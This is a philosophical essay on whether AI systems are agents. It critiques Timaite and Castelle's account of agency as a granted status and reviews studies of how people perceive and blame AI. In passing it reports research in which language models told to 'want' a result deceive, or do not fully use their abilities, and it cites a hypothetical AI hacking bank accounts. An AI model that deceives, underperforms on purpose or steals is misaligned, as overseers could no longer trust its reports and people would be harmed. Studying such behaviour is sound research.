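Bruno Latour held that an actor is whatever makes a difference to what happens, and that people and things produce agency together. In one of his examples, a hotel manager wants guests to leave their keys at the desk. A sign has little effect, so he attaches a heavy weight to each key, which guests are glad to be rid of. The manager, the sign, the weight and the guests all help bring the keys back. Karen Barad goes further and holds that separate things with powers of their own emerge only from relations. She draws on the physics of Niels Bohr, in which light behaves as a wave or as particles depending on the apparatus.

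The political theorist Sharon Krause argues that agency requires both an initiative of one's own and an effect on the world. The effect depends on how other people and things respond, which she calls uptake. As a student, she raised money door to door in an affluent white suburb of Boston. When a young black colleague sauntered back late to the car, the manager told him he could at least run. He replied that if he ran in that neighbourhood, people would think he had stolen a television. They would have assumed that a white colleague who ran was just in a hurry.

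A third claim is that agency is a status. *The Matrix of AI Agency* (Anicker, Flaßhoff and Marcinkowski, 2024) describes it as a licence to act that people grant and then monitor. Greta Timaite and Michael Castelle, in *Agents Without Agency*, give California's treatment of driverless cars as an example. In October 2023 the state suspended the driverless permits of the company Cruise, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. The suspension changed nothing inside the cars, but they were no longer allowed to drive without a human. Writing about autonomous weapons in 2016, Lucy Suchman and Jutta Weber had argued that autonomy is an effect of how people talk about machines and how they join them to humans or set them apart, rather than an intrinsic capacity of a machine. Their position therefore partly resembles Latour's.

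The three claims give different verdicts on the same cases:

| Case | Agency as an effect of a network | Agency as initiative plus uptake | Agency as a granted status |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weight on a hotel key | an actor, because it makes a difference | not an agent, though it helps the manager's agency | not an agent, because nobody licenses it to act |
| A castaway who catches a fish | acts together with the line, the hook and the sea | an agent, who needs only the material world to cooperate | unclear, because nobody is there to grant anything |
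| A driverless car after its permit is suspended | still an actor | an agent only if it can respond to norms | has lost some or all of its agency |

Krause herself rejects the widest version of the network claim. The political theorist Jane Bennett ascribes "agentic capacities" to electrons and the wind, among other things. Krause replies that nobody holds Hurricane Katrina accountable for the great misery it caused in New Orleans. She argues that an agent, unlike a mere cause, must be able to respond to norms, meaning ideas about what ought to be. That ability belongs to an individual. She also concedes that some actions, such as switching on a light, need no uptake from other people. A defender of point notions can accept most of this by separating the ability to act from success in using it, which depends on others.

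### Timaite and Castelle's six definitions

Timaite and Castelle mainly defend the status claim. They object that Latour's approach neglects power and accountability, and that analytic philosophers treat agency as something an individual simply has. To show that AI research shares the philosophers' assumption, they searched Google Scholar for phrases such as "AI agent" and "language agent" and read the most cited results. They followed citations backwards to find where each definition came from and forwards to see who had adopted it. From this material they picked a few definitions they considered exemplary, including some from robotics.

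They compared the definitions on a grid adapted from N. J. Enfield and Paul Kockelman, who study language and social life:

- Unit of analysis: the definition locates agency in an individual or distributes it among several people or things.
- Flexibility: the agent can determine whether a piece of behaviour occurs (control), design its behaviour to accomplish something (composition), and foresee how others will react (anticipation).
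- Accountability: others can praise or blame the agent and ask for its reasons (evaluation), and it can have a right (entitlement) or a duty (obligation) to behave in a certain way.

Timaite and Castelle's table of 1990s definitions covers Maes, Castelfranchi, Russell and Norvig, Smithers, Wooldridge and Jennings, and Franklin and Graesser. All six definitions include control and composition. Five treat agency as purely individual and include neither anticipation nor any element of accountability. The exception is the 1994 definition by Cristiano Castelfranchi, a researcher on systems of many interacting programs. Timaite and Castelle classify it as both individual and distributed, and list anticipation and obligation among its elements. In Castelfranchi's theory, an agent that does another a favour can expect one in return.

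Six hand-picked definitions cannot show how common an assumption was across a field. A search that starts from highly cited texts favours famous definitions, and a few more from Castelfranchi's specialty might have changed the proportions. The scoring is also open to dispute, because Wooldridge and Jennings name obligation among the human concepts in their strong notion of agency, yet the grid marks it as absent. Timaite and Castelle could reply that a program's internal record of an obligation is not a duty that anyone can hold the program to.

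The study's main limit is that its grid measures the definitions against a standard their creators did not accept, and a larger sample would not change that. Timaite and Castelle call the definitions incoherent *if* accountability is fundamental to agency. Their study gives good evidence that five well-known definitions left accountability out, but it cannot show that they should have included it, which requires an argument.

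### From accountability to agency

One can set out their argument in four steps:

1. To be an agent is, in part, to be accountable for what one does.
2. Accountability is social, because it consists in others' asking for reasons, praising, blaming and recognising rights and duties.
3. So agency is not a property of an individual.
4. So it makes no sense to say that an AI model's agency is increasing, as though agency were a quantity inside the model.

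Accountability here means answerability, which is wider than moral responsibility. A clerk is answerable for misfiling a letter even if she has done nothing immoral. But even this wide notion excludes the spider that crosses uneven ground and the rat that presses a lever, which answer to no one. Accountability therefore seems to belong to social or moral agency, a richer kind than agency as such. This fits the grid itself, since the castaway has control when she casts her line and composition when she baits the hook, and needs no one to hold her to account for either.

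The claim that accountability is social also confuses holding someone accountable with their being fit to be held accountable. In 1386 a court at Falaise in Normandy had a sow executed for killing a child. The court held the sow accountable, but few people would conclude that she had a duty she could have understood and kept. If her fitness to be held accountable depended on what she could understand, the court could be wrong about it.

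The underlying question is whether agency depends on people ascribing it. A banknote is money because people accept it, and it would stop being money if everyone stopped accepting it, whereas arsenic is poisonous whatever people think. Timaite and Castelle have evidence that people ascribe agency socially. Samoan speakers, for example, can mark "the boy" in "the boy threw the rock" differently from "the boy" in "the boy fell", which gives anthropologists a record of whom speakers treat as doing something. But people also classify poisons socially, with labels and laws, so one would expect to find social ascription whether agency is like money or like poison.

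Slavery is a hard case for the view that agency, like money, is only a status people grant. Slaveholding societies denied enslaved people many of the rights that go with being an agent. If the view were right, enslaved people would have lacked whatever agency the law and their owners withheld, and nobody could say that withholding it was a mistake about them. A defender can reply that enslaved people recognised one another as agents, so the status existed in their own community. That is true, but it makes the slaveholders' view one local practice among others. To say that the slaveholders were wrong, one has to point to what enslaved people could do, such as plan an escape or give reasons for refusing an order.

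Anicker and his co-authors avoid this difficulty by proposing, in a passage that Timaite and Castelle quote, to ask how people distinguish agents from non-agents instead of what agency "really" is. This research programme is compatible with any point notion of agency, just as a history of what people have considered poisonous is compatible with chemistry. It conflicts with such a notion only if someone adds that agency is nothing more than the distinction people draw.

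Some researchers instruct a language model to "want" a result and then report that it deceives. Timaite and Castelle conclude that such models are agents for these researchers, who have already treated them as agents, but not for everyone else. They compare the researchers to diviners who use their instruments to uncover a hidden intention. But if treating models as agents produced the results, the same treatment should produce similar results with any model. The models that Everitt and his co-authors tested received the same treatment and still differed consistently in how fully they used their abilities. Those differences came from the models, though this alone doesn't show that any of them was an agent.

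Even if agency includes accountability, and accountability is a relation, agency could still depend partly on what is inside an individual, just as whether a key fits a lock depends on the shapes of both. Zhang and Varshney's *Conceptualizing Agency* argues that people act intentionally within relationships in which others can understand and question their reasons. A sailor who hauls a rope in a storm may not know the whole plan, but he can rely on the captain's knowledge of it. Yet the paper denies that an AI system could take the captain's place, on the grounds that it lacks consciousness, which is an inner property. Vorhölter's encyclopedia entry *Agency* (2024) reports that anthropology broadly defines agency as the "socio-culturally mediated capacity to act". Such a capacity can depend on a culture for its development and still belong to the person who has it.

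A purely social account of agency must also explain who grants it. Anicker et al. hold that not every entity can. If only agents can grant agency, no one could have granted it to the first agent. The best answer is that the members of a group grant it to one another at the same time, just as people who adopt shells as money all start together. But people, unlike shells, can found such a group, presumably because they can recognise one another and keep track of who has done what.

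The fourth step fails even if the first three succeed, because a status can come in degrees. California can let a company test its cars with a safety driver, then without one, and then with paying passengers. Timaite and Castelle quote the anthropologist Laura Ahearn, who wrote that agency is not a quantity that anyone can measure. She may be right that no single number can measure it, but one can still say that a newer model plans further ahead than an older one, which is often all "increasing agency" needs to mean.

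Some of the disagreement would disappear if the two sides used different words. *Extended Creativity* (Gaggioli, Bartolotta and colleagues, 2025) uses "autonomy" for a system's internal capacity to work without human intervention, and "agency" for the influence people perceive it to have in a shared creative process. In this sense, an image generator could gain agency when an artist starts to treat it as a partner, even if its autonomy stays the same. Point notions, which treat agency as an internal property of an individual, are about something closer to what the paper calls autonomy.

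### Shifting the blame

Timaite and Castelle also warn that talk of agentic AI benefits the companies that sell it, because a company can blame the model when something goes wrong if the public believes the model acts by itself. They call for regulators to license such systems and decide in advance who is responsible for them. They also suggest asking users whether they would blame an AI agent for a failure, or give it a gift and expect one back. They expect these questions to sound absurd, partly because the models do not keep learning from what happens to them.

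At least one company has tried something like this defence. Air Canada's website chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. When he asked for the money, the airline denied liability for the chatbot's answer. In February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia took the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected the idea and ordered the airline to pay.

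The warning doesn't depend on a relational view of agency. Rehak (2025) reaches the same conclusion in *AI Narrative Breakdown* while treating agency as a property of an individual, with strict requirements: an intention of one's own, an internal representation of the situation and a moment of conscious decision. He finds none of these in AI systems, so he says that calling them agents diverts attention from the organisations that build and use them.

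The warning also does not show that AI systems lack agency. A delivery driver is an agent, and in many legal systems her employer is still liable if she damages a gate during her round. A program's owner could be liable in the same way, even if the program were an agent by every definition considered so far. A network notion of agency, however, may make it easier to escape blame. A company that accepts Latour's view can say that the users, the training data and the airline's confusing website all contributed to the error. The sociologist Monica Casper similarly argued in 1994 that ascribing agency to things can hide the power of the people behind them.

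Experiments can test whether the talk really shifts blame. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) describes an experiment in which people read one of three stories about an AI system that hacks bank accounts to make money. In the first, the user chose both the goal and the method. In the second, the user chose the goal and the AI chose the method, and in the third the AI chose both. Participants who read the first story judged the user to be more of a cause than the AI, although the AI carried out the theft. In the other two stories, participants thought the AI was better able to foresee the outcome.

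The stories differed in what the AI did, so this experiment cannot show the effect of describing the same conduct in different words. Minjoo Joo came closer in experiments published in 2024, in which people blamed an AI more for a wrong when they had been led to see its mind as more humanlike. But people can blame the AI more without blaming the company less, and Timaite and Castelle's warning holds only if the company benefits.

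### What changes when one part changes

Suppose a company tests its booking software with two language models, one careful and one hasty, on two versions of an airline's website. These are the percentages of correct bookings:

| | Clear website | Confusing website |
|---|---|---|
| Careful model | 90 | 85 |
| Hasty model | 90 | 30 |

The rate of correct bookings is 60 percentage points higher with the careful model on the clear site than with the hasty model on the confusing site. How much of this difference is due to the model depends on which the company changes first, the model or the website. If it first switches to the hasty model, the rate stays the same, and switching to the confusing site then lowers it by 60 points. If it switches sites first, the rate falls by 5 points, and switching models then lowers it by another 55. The model's share is therefore 0 or 55 points, and there is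 no basis in the figures for preferring either order. The biologist Richard Lewontin made the same point in 1974 about attempts to divide a trait between genes and environment.

These figures support the network notion's best claim, that one often cannot attribute separate portions of an outcome to individual actors. They also show why a failure need not come from a faulty part, since the hasty model and the confusing website each do well with a better partner. Krause gives a historical example from the ecologist Aldo Leopold. When settlers cleared and grazed the cane-lands of Kentucky, bluegrass grew. Leopold asked whether the same pioneers would have held out if the soil had produced a worthless weed. An account of what was inside the pioneers could not explain why they succeeded.

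But the network notion does not explain why bookings on the confusing site go wrong when the company swaps one model for another and the traveller, the airline and the payment system stay the same. Explaining this requires describing how the two models differ. Perhaps the careful one checks the date again before it pays and the hasty one does not. The difference would also carry over to other tasks. If the company used the hasty model to reserve hotel rooms, with a different website and different customers, one would expect similar mistakes whenever the pages were confusing. That expectation comes from a description of the model and could not be drawn from a description of the original network.

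Rabiza suggests how a follower of Latour could answer. Latour called a stable alliance of actors a "black box" when people take its inner workings for granted and notice only its inputs and outputs. An AI system is such a box, and opening it reveals another network of designers, hardware, algorithms, training data and even users. The model's habits would then be effects of this hidden network.

This answer partly supports the point notion, because it explains what a model does by its functional organisation. The rest mixes up the parts of a system with its history. Deleting the training data after training won't change the model's answers, but deleting a layer of the network probably will. The training data explain how the model came to be organised as it is, and that organisation explains what it does now. People need the history to decide whom to blame, but to predict the next booking they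 mostly need the present organisation.

### Does opacity make a machine look like an agent?

Rabiza also has a hypothesis about when people think in each way, based on the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's contrast between fast, automatic thinking and slow, deliberate thinking. He suggests that when a system is opaque, people notice only that a result quickly follows an action, and they automatically treat the machine as the one who acted. When they can see how it works, they start to ask what each part does and how the system fits into a larger network of people and machines. He therefore predicts that the more interpretable a system is, the less agency people will perceive in it, and the less they will see it as a single agent. He left both predictions for others to test.

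Researchers usually measure perceived agency with ratings. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) uses two ratings from 0 to 100, one for how far generative AI can make plans and work towards goals and one for how far it can exercise self-control. Such scores are hard to compare between studies. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025) reviews one study whose participants placed a social robot between a young chimpanzee and a five-year-old child in agency, and another whose participants placed every robot below a frog. Testing the hypothesis therefore requires experiments that show different groups the same system and vary only how much of its workings they can see.

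Two controlled experiments come close to testing this, and their results conflict. In 2020 Caroline van Straten and colleagues reported on 144 children aged eight and nine who played with a small humanoid robot. The children who learned beforehand that the robot lacked human psychological abilities later perceived it as less humanlike than the others did. In 2017 Robert Wortham, Andreas Theodorou and Joanna Bryson had people watch a wheeled robot, with or without a display of its decision-making as it moved. The display greatly improved their understanding of the robot's behavior. In one condition, those who understood it better were also more inclined to say that it was thinking, and the display did not change judgments of the robot's intelligence in any condition.

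The two kinds of disclosure probably had different effects because their content differed. The children learned that the robot had no mind, which comes close to telling them the answer. Wortham's display showed the robot's priorities and how it was acting on them, which is how one would describe an agent. Transparency about goals may therefore increase perceived agency, while transparency about mechanisms reduces it. If so, interpretability has no single effect on perceived agency, and Rabiza's hypothesis is too simple.

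Results on chatbots are also mixed. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026) had 22 adults talk to a chatbot called Day for an average of about 26 days, exchanging about 168 messages each. Day followed one of two hidden strategies. In one it kept asking about the same topic, and in the other it claimed to be bored and changed the subject, which made it seem to have a mind of its own. In a final interview, the researchers showed each participant Day's profile of them, its stored memories and its goals for each conversation. Some felt empowered, and others were disenchanted.

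The disenchantment fits Rabiza's hypothesis, but the study was not designed to measure the effect's size or cause. It had no comparison group, and every participant saw the hidden strategy last, after reading excerpts from other people's chats that already showed some of Day's habits.

A system need not be opaque for people to see agency in it. For *A Life of Its Own*, Feng, Xiao and Shen (2026) interviewed ten women who had built or modified their own AI companions, nine of whom described the companion as a romantic partner. The women had added memory files, tools and timers that started the model while they were away. They understood these mechanisms and still felt that the companion made its own choices. As they saw it, they had set the timer, but the companion decided whether to write to them and what to say.

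This counts against a simple version of the hypothesis, though less than it first seems to. Feng and her co-authors recruited people who already had a lasting relationship with a companion, so their sample would have excluded anyone whom technical knowledge had put off. The women also understood the timer and the instructions they had written, but they could not inspect the computation that turned those instructions into a message, and that was where they located the companion's autonomy. Rabiza could say they did so because the computation was opaque, while Feng and her co-authors say it was because the design left a choice open there. Since both are true of the same part of these systems, the interviews cannot separate the two explanations.

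Competence is another possible cause. *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge* (2026) studied people who used a plain-text translation tool with no face, voice or personality. Participants who rated the tool's intelligence one standard deviation higher also rated its agency, meaning its understanding, anticipation and planning, about two thirds of a standard deviation higher on average (standardised coefficient 0.65). They all judged the same tool, so the transparency of its design cannot explain why their ratings differed. The result is a correlation, so seeing the tool as an agent might equally have made it seem more intelligent.

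Unpredictability has better experimental support. In 2010 Adam Waytz and colleagues reported that people ascribed more humanlike minds to machines that seemed unpredictable, and argued that people do this to gain a sense of understanding and control. Opaque systems are often unpredictable, but some are predictable. Most people cannot say how a pocket calculator works, yet they know what it will do and rarely see it as an agent.

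Rabiza's other prediction, that opacity makes people see one agent where there are many actors, has less evidence to support it. *Less Interaction But More Explanation* (2026) points out that someone who uses a system of several cooperating programs may take it for a single source, and so overlook disagreements among the programs behind an answer. The paper argues that this risk exists but does not measure it. To test the prediction, researchers could give two groups the same booking software, show only one group which program searched, which compared fares and which paid, and then ask both groups who chose the flight.
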